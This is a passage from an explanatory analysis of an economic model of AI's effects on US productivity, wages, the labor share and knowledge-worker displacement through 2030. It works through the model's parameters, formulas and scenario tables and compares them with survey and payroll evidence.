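With a gain of 1.6, the substantial scenario's TFP would rise by more than 8 percent instead of 3. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that figure, with good reason. Claude's estimates are based only on the conversation, so Tamkin and McCrory could not count the time people later spend checking and correcting the work. Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

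Tamkin and McCrory calculated that savings of this size would add 1.8 percent a year to US labor productivity if today's AI spread to the whole economy over ten years. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Anthropic later reduced this to about 1 percentage point a year to allow for tasks on which AI is unreliable.

### From selected tasks to all the others

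People mostly bring AI the tasks where they expect it to help, which inflates estimates from conversations with Claude. In METR's second trial, selection lowered the estimate instead, because developers kept the tasks where they expected AI to help most out of the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6 percent across the tasks that remained, but 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help, so it would probably help less with the tasks they do without it.

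Time saved can also overstate the value of what people do with AI. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, the benefit is whatever the dashboard is worth, which may be much less than several days' pay. Because questions about speed can miss this difference, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. In a separate analysis of work with coding agents, METR (2026) estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, and treated those figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain.

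Correcting AI's work takes time too. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers kept about two thirds of AI outputs with minor edits or none, revised 27 percent more extensively and largely redid 5 percent. However, Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time people said they saved, so AI may still have saved time on work that needed heavy editing.

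The model's productivity gain is an average over the task instances people do with AI, so selection causes no error as long as people keep using AI for the same kinds of work. But in the substantial scenario, AI's share of all work grows more than eightfold by 2030, so nearly nine tenths of the work done with AI that year is work people did without it in 2026, either because AI couldn't do it or because they hadn't chosen to use it.

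In the scenario, the average gain rises from 0.35 to 0.45 while people start using AI for all this work. That could happen if AI improves quickly enough, or if companies reorganize around it. But if the gain by 2030 reaches 0.60 on the kinds of work people already did with AI in 2026 and averages 0.25 on the rest, the overall average is 0.29, slightly below the modest scenario's value. TFP then rises by about 2 percent instead of 3, even though AI has become much better at the work people used it for in 2026.

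## Automation, new tasks and who receives the gains

Capability, adoption and the productivity gain determine how much the economy saves by using AI. Two more numbers determine how much work people lose and, through that, how much of the saving reaches workers.

The automation share, ψ, is the share of task instances performed by AI that it does outright instead of augmenting a worker. Users set it with the explorer's autonomy question. The reinstatement ratio, ρ, is the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work AI automates. A ratio of 0.25 means one new task for every four that AI takes over.

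| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Work AI does outright | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Reinstatement ratio, ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| New human work | 1% | 2.25% | 0% |
| Net loss of human work | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

AI does 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of human work is 27 times as large. Even under the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI's reach and use, choosing different values for ψ and ρ can remove most of the consequences for workers.

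### Telling automation from augmentation

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a contract review from $100 to $64. If AI augments a lawyer, the model treats the whole $64 as pay for the lawyer's time. If AI automates the review, the whole $64 goes to capital, meaning the owners of the computers and software that do it.

Augmentation also reduces the need for workers, but by much less. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.45, so each review takes 36 percent less of a lawyer's time. Because reviews are cheaper, clients buy about 25 percent more of them, and the total time lawyers spend on reviews falls by about 20 percent, compared with 100 percent under automation.

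Many real cases fall in between. Anthropic's economists have used at least three ways to classify work such as a lawyer checking a contract drafted by AI. In their survey of US adults, Korinek and colleagues count "AI does most of it, with workers checking" as half automation. In Anthropic's statistics on how people use Claude, the draft would probably count as automation if the lawyer simply asked for it. And on the explorer's page, Anthropic lists reviewing an AI-proposed care plan among a nurse's new tasks, so the planning counts as automation and the checking as reinstatement.

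A rough way to settle such cases is to compare what is spent on labor and on computing. If the lawyer's checking costs $60 and the computing costs $4, nearly all the money goes to labor, and augmentation is the better description even if AI wrote every word. If the checking costs $10 and the computing costs $30, automation is the closer description.

A higher automation share raises GDP but lowers wages, even when each use of AI saves the same amount. If the share were 0.50 instead of 0.75 in the substantial scenario, the average wage in 2030 would be about 2.7 percent above the no-AI path instead of 1.9 percent, leaving unemployment aside. GDP would be lower because the economy would add less capital.

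In the model, the technology determines which instances AI automates. Firms can't decide to keep a worker involved, and developers can't choose to build tools that assist people. Users who expect such choices to matter have to lower the automation share themselves.

### Evidence on automated use

The values for ψ come partly from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The index sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation: directive use, such as asking Claude to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as asking it to edit an email and then make the email more casual. The other three (task iteration, validation and learning) count as augmentation.

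In September 2025, Anthropic found automated patterns in 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies' own software call Claude, and in about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. The substantial scenario's 0.75 and the modest scenario's 0.50 come from these figures. Nobody has measured anything like the extreme scenario's 0.90, which Korinek and colleagues chose to represent a world where people routinely hand work to AI agents.

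More recent figures don't show a clear rise in automation. According to the trade publication PPC Land, augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, which leaves at most 47% for automation. In the index's March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic, but that fall is probably misleading. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for a growing part of API traffic and splits each job into many small calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. A long job that a programmer has handed over entirely can therefore look like a series of small exchanges.

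For the newest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided by itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. To produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. If work continues to move from chat to agents, the automation share should rise.

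None of this measures ψ directly. The model weights tasks by pay, while the index counts conversations, and 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February were personal. Weighting by pay might well lower the figure, because people seem to stay involved when the work is valuable. In the June data, conversations about the work of the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those about the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn.

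A value of 0.50 fits how people use chat today. The substantial scenario's 0.75 depends on one API figure from 2025 and on the expectation that agents will spread.

### New work for people

The evidence for the reinstatement ratio is historical. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987 but were only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario's ratio of 0.50 continues the more recent pattern. The values of 0.25 and 0 assume that AI will create less new work for people than earlier technologies did, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

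Changes at Anthropic itself give an early indication of what the new work might be. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, they took up what the researchers call "meta-work", which involves building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the agents' work.

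Some of this is new human work in the model's sense, but some is overhead from using AI. The productivity gain should already account for the time people spend checking AI's output, so a user who also counts that time as reinstatement counts it twice. Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, but the company was changing so quickly that this is hard to interpret.

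Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a wider group, drawing on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. The reorganized jobs probably include some new tasks, but interviews can't show how many new tasks there are for each one AI has taken over. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas complained that nobody really tracks which jobs AI creates or destroys, and that the government rarely updates its database of occupational tasks.

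This is unfortunate, because the results are sensitive to ρ. In the substantial scenario, again leaving unemployment aside, the average wage ends up about 0.6 percent above the no-AI path if ρ is 0 and about 3.0 percent above it if ρ is 0.50.

Oddly, a higher ratio leads to a smaller gain in output. GDP per worker rises by about 11 percent with no new tasks and by about 7 percent with a ratio of 0.50. In the model, a new human task replaces an old task that machines did, and it adds nothing to output by being new. If new tasks produce things people want and couldn't have before, as many past ones did, the model understates their value.

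### How the labor share falls

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls from 60 percent of income to 56.1 percent. According to Korinek and colleagues, that drop is slightly smaller than the decline in the US labor share over the four decades after 1980. AI affects the share through three channels.

Automation moves tasks from labor to capital. Workers lose all the pay they received for those tasks, even if automation saves employers only a little money. New tasks offset part of this loss.

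The second channel benefits workers. When a task becomes cheaper, total spending on it falls, so a larger share of spending goes to the work people still do.

Finally, AI increases demand for capital, which raises the price of using it. On the no-AI path, using $100 of capital for a year costs $11.50, of which $5 covers wear and $6.50 is the owner's net return. When this price rises, people reduce their use of capital by a smaller percentage, so capital receives a larger share of total spending.

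The model's exact formula for the labor share combines all three:

labor share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψmd × (e^(−(1−σ)a) − ρ)] × e^((1−σ)Δln r)

Here 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of capital and labor before AI, md is the share of work done with AI, σ is the elasticity across tasks, and Δln r is the rise in the price of capital in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, the calculation goes as follows:

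1. AI does 0.75 × 0.12 of all work outright, so ψmd is 0.09.
2. With σ at 0.5 and a at 0.45, e^(−0.225) is 0.80. Spending on the automated tasks falls to 80 percent of its old level.
3. Subtracting the reinstatement ratio of 0.25 leaves 0.55.
4. The expression in square brackets is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.09 × 0.55, or 0.430. This would be capital's share if its price had not changed.
5. The price of capital rises by 4.6 percent, or 0.045 in logarithms. Half of that is 0.0225, and e^0.0225 is 1.023.
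6. Capital's share is 0.430 × 1.023, or 0.439, which leaves 0.561 for labor.

The same calculation for the other scenarios shows which steps matter most.

| Percentage points of income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share before AI | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Tasks move to capital | −1.2 | −5.4 | −16.2 |
| New human tasks | +0.6 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Spending shifts to remaining human work | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 |
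| Capital's price rises | −0.2 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Labor share in 2030 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The effects of spending and of capital's price nearly cancel in the substantial scenario, so the labor share depends almost entirely on how many tasks move to capital and how many new ones appear. The cancellation also makes the labor share less sensitive to the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ), which is poorly measured. If σ were 1, the spending and price effects would both be zero and the labor share would be 56.0 percent.

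Korinek and colleagues' formula leaves out productivity growth in the tasks machines were already doing before 2024. If AI made factories and power plants cheaper to run, spending would shift toward human work, as in the second channel, and the labor share would fall less.

### Why wages can rise anyway

In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 2.1 percent above the no-AI path, even though workers receive a smaller share of income. GDP is 8.3 percent higher and slightly fewer people have jobs, so output per employed person is 9.2 percent higher. Workers receive 56.1 percent of income instead of 60, or 0.935 times their old share, and multiplying 1.092 by 0.935 gives 1.021. Knowledge workers' pay ends up slightly below the no-AI path, while other workers' pay is above it on average.

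Capital receives far more of the extra output than labor does. In the substantial scenario, total labor income is 1.4 percent higher than without AI and capital income is 18.9 percent higher, so workers get about a tenth of the additional GDP. Their share is a little over a fifth in the modest scenario and about one percent in the extreme one.

These shares exaggerate how much capital owners gain, because much of their extra income pays for capital that somebody first had to finance and that wears out. A fairer comparison uses the rise in total factor productivity. In any economy where wages and payments to capital add up to output, that rise has to show up in the prices of labor and capital:

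0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in capital's price ≈ rise in TFP

TFP rises by about 3 percent in the substantial scenario. The higher price of capital accounts for 1.8 percentage points of that (0.4 × 0.045), which leaves a little over 1 point for wages. By this measure, owners of capital get roughly three fifths of the gain.

In the same equation, each 1 percent rise in the price of capital lowers wages by two thirds of a percent. If the economy could add capital without raising its price, workers would receive the whole productivity gain, and wages in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5 percent above the no-AI path. If capital is so scarce that the effect of its rising price outweighs the productivity gain, wages fall.

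In a survey linked to usage data for about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay. But these users had chosen to delegate their own work, while the losses in the model fall on people whose tasks someone else hands to AI.

### When capital is scarce

The capital supply elasticity, ε, determines how far capital's price rises. At the model's value of 3, a 1 percent rise in what capital earns increases its supply by 3 percent. Korinek and colleagues reran two scenarios with other values.

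| Capital supply elasticity, ε | 1 | 3 | 6 | Perfectly elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| GDP, gap from no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average wage, gap from no-AI path | −1.6% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Capital stock, gap from no-AI path | 9.3% | 13.8% | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Net return to capital | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Labor share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
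| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| GDP, gap from no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Average wage, gap from no-AI path | −9.2% | 9.7% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Capital stock, gap from no-AI path | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 can range from 9.2 percent below the no-AI path to 30.1 percent above it under the same assumptions about AI. GDP rises and the labor share falls in every column.

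Outside reviewers persuaded Anthropic to let AI raise the return to capital, and the last column also shows how much this changed the results. Without that effect, the average wage would rise by 5.6 percent instead of 2.1 percent in the substantial scenario, and by 30.1 percent instead of 9.7 percent in the extreme one.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that replace workers without saving much. If software does a $100 contract review for $95, workers lose $100 of pay and the economy gains only $5. If capital is plentiful, the average wage would still rise slightly, because the displaced lawyers can do other work and everyone benefits from the saving. If capital is scarce, demand for computers drives up their price, and the increase can easily exceed the saving.

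Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the value of ε below which AI lowers the average wage:

ε* ≈ (1/0.6) × [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))]

The term (1 − ρ)/a compares the work people lose with the saving from automating it. More automation, fewer new tasks and smaller savings all raise the threshold, so the supply of capital must be more elastic for wages to rise. The formula gives a threshold of 1.3 for the substantial scenario and 1.0 for the extreme one, but these are too low because the formula understates the threshold when changes are large. Solving the exact equations, without unemployment, gives about 1.7 and 2.0. The model sets the elasticity at 3, which is above both, though not by a wide margin.

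In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which workers as a group lose. They take AI's reach, use and productivity gain from the substantial scenario, and the automation share, the reinstatement ratio and the difficulty of finding a new job from the extreme scenario. They set ε to 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Workers would have received 60 percent of GDP without AI, so they lose about 7 percent of their income. Fully compensating knowledge workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

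The label "so-so" fits this case only loosely, because a productivity gain of 0.45 is substantial. Workers lose because AI automates nearly every task it affects, creates no new tasks and competes for scarce capital. Even with ε at its usual value of 3, the automation and lack of new tasks would reduce the average wage gain to about zero, so wages can stagnate even if AI is very good at the work it does.

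### Whether the economy can add capital that fast

Korinek and colleagues chose the value of 3 as a compromise. They started from work by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, whose estimate of how savings respond to returns implies an elasticity of about 6. Moll and his co-authors considered their figure conservative, because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply, and their model economy takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues therefore halved it. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they went higher because the capital AI needs is mostly computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance on world markets.

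One way to test this is to convert the extra capital into dollars. In the model, the capital stock is about three and a half times annual GDP, or roughly $117 trillion on the no-AI path in 2030. The substantial scenario requires 13.8 percent more, or $16 trillion. Nearly all of that has to be invested after mid-2026, at about $4.6 trillion a year. This is 14 percent of GDP, on top of investment of about 24 percent of GDP on the no-AI path. The extreme scenario requires an extra $66 trillion, or about $19 trillion a year, which is around half of GDP. With ε at 1, the extreme scenario would still require extra investment of about a third of GDP each year.

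The modest scenario passes this test easily, since its extra investment is only about 2 percent of GDP a year. The substantial scenario would require a much larger investment boom than the country is used to, perhaps with a lot of foreign money. The extreme scenario's capital stock is very hard to believe. The model allows it because it leaves out households' decisions about how much to save and assumes foreigners can finance some of the investment. If they did, part of the income from capital would go abroad, and Americans would gain less than the increase in US GDP.

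Korinek and colleagues acknowledge another omission that has an effect in the same direction. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so they require a higher return to do it. Economists usually represent this with an Euler equation, which links the return savers require to the growth of their consumption. The model doesn't include one, but Korinek and colleagues write that adding it could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to do so in a future version.

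The effect could be large. In a common textbook version, the required return rises by one percentage point for each point of growth in consumption. If consumption grew as fast as GDP in the extreme scenario, at 15.4 percent a year instead of 2, savers would want a net return of about 20 percent, while the return in the model is 8.3 percent. The 20 percent figure is probably too high, because consumption would lag behind GDP during an investment boom and foreign savers might not expect such growth at home. But even half the increase in the required return would bring it to about 13 percent. In the table above, a return of 10.3 percent already leaves the average wage 9.2 percent below the no-AI path.

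## Losing a job and finding another

The average wage can rise while many knowledge workers are losing their jobs. In all three built-in scenarios, employment falls in knowledge work and rises in all other occupations. How many people are unemployed during this shift depends on how quickly pay adjusts and how easily people can change occupations. Users set the ease of changing occupations with the explorer's adjustment question.

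### Why knowledge work shrinks

Korinek and colleagues calculate the size of the shift out of knowledge work from the demand for workers in occupations that AI doesn't affect. In the model, AI doesn't make cooks or electricians more productive, so demand for their work depends only on total output and their pay. Demand rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in output and falls by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in pay. AI raises output by more than pay, so employers in these occupations want more workers. AI doesn't change the size of the labor force, so the extra workers have to come from knowledge work.

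If people could change occupations instantly, employment outside knowledge work would grow by approximately

(1 − ρ) × ψmd + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ)md × a

The part before the plus sign is the net loss of human work to automation, 0.0675 in the substantial scenario. The rest is the labor AI saves by assisting people, only 0.007. Automation therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the shift.

The exact equations give 7.9 percent more jobs outside knowledge work and 4.8 percent fewer within it, though the smaller percentage applies to a larger group. In the extreme scenario, there are 39 percent more jobs outside knowledge work and 23 percent fewer within it. Actual employment in the model moves toward these targets with delays.

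### A displaced worker, month by month

The model repeats the same steps every month:

1. AI reduces demand for knowledge workers. Their pay would have to fall for firms to keep them all, but each month it closes only about 6 percent of the gap.
2. At the pay that remains, firms want fewer knowledge workers than they have. They stop replacing people who quit, and if that isn't enough, they lay people off.
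3. Unemployed people look for work both inside and outside their old group of occupations, but their search is less effective outside it.
4. The growing occupations advertise jobs to replace people who quit and to fill part of their shortage of workers.
5. Some searchers find jobs. They earn the going wage in their new group at once and count as members of it from then on, while everyone else keeps looking.

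In normal times, 0.63 percent of knowledge workers quit each month. In the substantial scenario, the target for knowledge employment falls by about 0.2 percent a month in 2029, when it falls fastest. Firms can shrink at that rate by not replacing some of the workers who quit, so the equations should produce no layoffs. Unemployment still rises, because people who quit find fewer openings in their old field. In the extreme scenario, the target falls by about 1.2 percent a month during 2029, which is faster than workers normally quit, so firms have to lay people off.

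### Searching in two places

The model measures how much effective job search each group of occupations receives:

S_C = U_C + μ × U_N

S_N = μ × U_C + U_N

U_C is the number of unemployed people from knowledge work, and U_N is the number from other occupations. S_C and S_N are the search efforts for knowledge jobs and for all other jobs. The search discount, μ, is how effective a search outside one's old group is compared with a search inside it, so a lower value means a harder switch, despite the name. At 0.17, 100 unemployed coders add as much competition for jobs outside knowledge work as 17 unemployed people from those other occupations. At 0.04, they add as much as four.

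A matching function then turns search effort and job openings into hires. It represents the time that employers and applicants need to find each other. Doubling both search effort and openings doubles hires, but increasing only one does little when the other is scarce. Hires in a month can never exceed 76 percent of either.

This ceiling has a large effect when μ is low. A displaced knowledge worker's chance of getting a job outside knowledge work in any one month is at most 0.76 × μ, which is 13 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and 3 percent in the extreme one. At 3 percent a month, it would take nearly two years for half of the searchers to move into other work, even if the growing occupations advertised unlimited jobs. This calculation leaves out searchers who find another knowledge job.

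The extreme scenario therefore combines mass unemployment with a labor shortage. By 2030, unemployed knowledge workers make up about 10 percent of the labor force, compared with 1.8 percent in normal times. Yet the effective search for jobs outside knowledge work is slightly lower than normal, because each unemployed knowledge worker adds so little to it and fewer people from other occupations are unemployed.

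### Where the search discount comes from

The modest scenario's 0.17 comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. Korinek and colleagues used data for 2010–19 and removed apparent job changes that were coding errors. Among unemployed people who found work, 19 percent of those from knowledge occupations took a job outside them, and 11 percent of those from other occupations took a knowledge job.

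These percentages depend partly on which group was hiring more. Suppose that, for the same search effort, other occupations hire R times as many people as knowledge occupations do. The odds that a job-finder from knowledge work lands outside it are then μ × R, and the odds of a move in the opposite direction are μ / R. Multiplying the two cancels R and leaves μ²:

- The odds of leaving knowledge work are 19/81, or 0.235.
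- The odds of entering it are 11/89, or 0.124.
- The square root of 0.235 × 0.124 is 0.17.

Korinek and colleagues use lower values of μ in the other scenarios, 0.08 in the substantial one and 0.04 in the extreme one, for two reasons. First, switching rates vary widely around the average. Unemployed sales and office workers took a job outside knowledge work 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals did so only 10 percent of the time, which on its own would imply a μ of about 0.09. Second, they expect switching to be harder when a large part of a group is searching at once for jobs that other occupations haven't yet created.

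The figure for managers and professionals supports a value of about 0.08 if AI mostly displaces them. If AI mostly displaces office and sales staff, the same data support a value above 0.17. The crowding argument is weaker, because the model already makes jobs harder to find when there are many searchers or few openings, so lowering μ to account for crowding partly counts it twice. However, crowding could also fill up training courses, which the model leaves out.

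Nobody has direct evidence for the 0.04 figure, and past data could also make switching look harder than it would be. An unemployed accountant in 2015 had little reason to look outside knowledge work, so a low rate of switching may partly reflect what people preferred. With far fewer accounting jobs, more accountants would probably try something else.

Korinek and colleagues relate these values to search times by treating 0.17 as a three-month search and reducing μ in proportion as the search gets longer. A value of 0.08 then corresponds to a little over six months, and 0.04 to about thirteen. They use this rule only to translate people's answers into values of μ. The waits the model produces depend on how many jobs are open and can be much longer.

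Another assumption is that employers in growing occupations advertise openings for a fixed share of their worker shortage each month: 10 percent in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial one and 50 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore has the employers who react fastest, but also the workers who find it hardest to switch. The 3 percent ceiling limits how much the faster reaction helps.

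### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Knowledge workers' relative pay can differ from its market-clearing level. Wage rigidity, ξ, is the share of this difference that remains after a year. At 0, pay adjusts immediately. The model uses 0.5, so half the difference is left after a year. At 0.9, the difference would take about seven years to halve.

| Wage rigidity, ξ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
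| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| Knowledge workers' pay, gap from no-AI path | – | −0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Other workers' pay, gap from no-AI path | – | 5.9% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | – | −3.9% | −4.6% | −5.0% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | – | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| Knowledge workers' pay, gap from no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | 2.8% |
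| Other workers' pay, gap from no-AI path | 70.1% | 33.6% | 25.8% | 21.1% |
| Average wage, gap from no-AI path | 1.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| GDP, gap from no-AI path | 36.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 29.2% |

With fully flexible pay, the extreme scenario has almost no unemployment problem. Knowledge workers keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. With very rigid pay, those who still have jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

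The average wage is misleading here because it covers only people with jobs, so it is highest when unemployment is highest. Total pay is a better guide to how knowledge workers do as a group. It falls by about 43 percent with flexible pay, 31 percent at the model's usual setting and 27 percent with very rigid pay. The group loses less when pay is rigid because lower pay saves relatively few jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting pay by 10 percent raises the number of jobs by only about 5 percent. But when pay is rigid, a much larger share of the loss falls on people without work.

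Employers typically reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, so pay is rigid for people who keep their jobs, which suggests a ξ near 0.9. But pay is flexible for people who change jobs, because new hires' pay follows productivity closely. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5, arguing that employers do cut pay when a shock is large and clearly permanent. They note that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that inflation lowered real wages by several percent within two years during 2021–23.

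All workers in the model earn the same wage before AI, but in the flexible case, other workers earn almost three times as much as knowledge workers by 2030. Oddly, hardly anyone leaves knowledge work. People in the model can change groups only by first becoming unemployed, and a better wage elsewhere doesn't make them more likely to quit. New entrants to the labor force join each group in proportion to its size, whatever it pays. In reality, some office workers would surely retrain while still employed, and many students would choose other careers. Both would narrow the pay gap and, when pay is rigid, reduce unemployment.

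### NPR's 14 percent

NPR reported that in the extreme case nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half find new ones. Korinek and colleagues give a 21.5 percent fall in knowledge employment and an unemployment rate of 11.9 percent. These figures are compatible, but they are percentages of different groups.

Knowledge workers are 62.4 percent of all workers, so a 21.5 percent fall in their number equals 13.4 percent of all workers (0.624 × 0.215). Counting from 2024 instead of mid-2026 brings the figure closer to NPR's. It adds at least 0.2 percentage points, because AI has already moved a few people by mid-2026 in the model.

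Unemployment rises from 3.8 to 11.9 percent of the labor force. This 8.1-point increase equals about 8.4 people for every 100 who had jobs in mid-2026. If knowledge work loses 13.4 jobs per 100 and total employment falls by 8.4, other occupations must add 5.0. These new jobs replace about 37 percent of the lost ones, which fits "less than half".

| For every 100 workers in mid-2026 | Substantial | Extreme |
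|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost in knowledge work | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Jobs added in other occupations | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fall in total employment | 0.7 | 8.4 |

The substantial scenario's figures match a chart on Anthropic's page for the explorer, which labels them as workers displaced, crossed over and still needing to move.

The figures are net changes in the number of jobs, although NPR's wording suggests that someone followed these workers and counted how many found new jobs. Many more people than 14 in 100 would lose or leave a job over three and a half years, and many of them would find another in knowledge work. Some of the lost jobs are vacancies that firms chose not to fill, so nobody was laid off.

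### Whether exposed occupations have to shrink

Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that they could grow because of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who saw that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people who could never afford a lawyer may start to use one, and employment in law could rise.

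The model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of 0.5, so people buy only a little more of a task when it gets cheaper. But a higher elasticity alone wouldn't easily reverse the result. Under the substantial scenario's other assumptions, knowledge employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 3.6, and published estimates range from below 1 to somewhat above 1. If AI automated a quarter of the work it was used for, rather than three quarters, an elasticity of about 1.5 would be enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI will automate.

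However, the model also leaves out one way automation could create jobs. It treats a lawyer's tasks as separate products, so in the model, cheap contract reviews don't bring in clients who then need the same lawyer in court. Where customers buy the whole service, automating one part could increase demand for the people who do the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that every exposed occupation will shrink, though the effect matters less as AI takes over more of the tasks in each job.

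The model also misses changes in pay within an occupation, because it assumes everyone in knowledge work earns the same wage. Korinek and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating the tasks in a job that need little expertise raises pay for the remaining work, while automating the expert tasks lowers it.

### What displacement costs a person

Anthropic's reviewers also objected that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives a very coarse picture of what losing a job costs them. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research showing that displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

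In the model, a displaced knowledge worker who moves to a new occupational group immediately receives that group's full wage, with no loss for experience that no longer counts. In the extreme scenario, this worker ends up earning about 50 percent more than a former colleague who kept a job in knowledge work. The tool therefore makes changing occupations look much better for the people who manage it than past experience suggests. Korinek and colleagues suggest adding differences in skill and tenure in later versions.

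People can also give up looking for work, which the model doesn't include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost such jobs, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had jobs again, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent had left the labor force.

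The comparison with the model is rough, because these workers lost their jobs for many reasons and the bureau counts people rather than jobs. About two thirds of them had work again, which is close to the substantial scenario, where jobs in other occupations replace 72 percent of those lost, and far above the 37 percent in the extreme scenario. If a similar share of displaced knowledge workers gave up looking for work, measured unemployment would be lower than in the model, but those workers would be no better off.

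### Evidence from exposed occupations

So far, researchers have found no broad loss of jobs to AI, but a growing gap among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and about 6 percent overall.

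Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore about 19 percent smaller than if it had grown as fast as the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, which is also how employment shrinks in the model when the decline is slow. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not AI could do much of the work. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist with the work. This pattern also fits the model.

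It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found differences between exposed and other occupations before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but they reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

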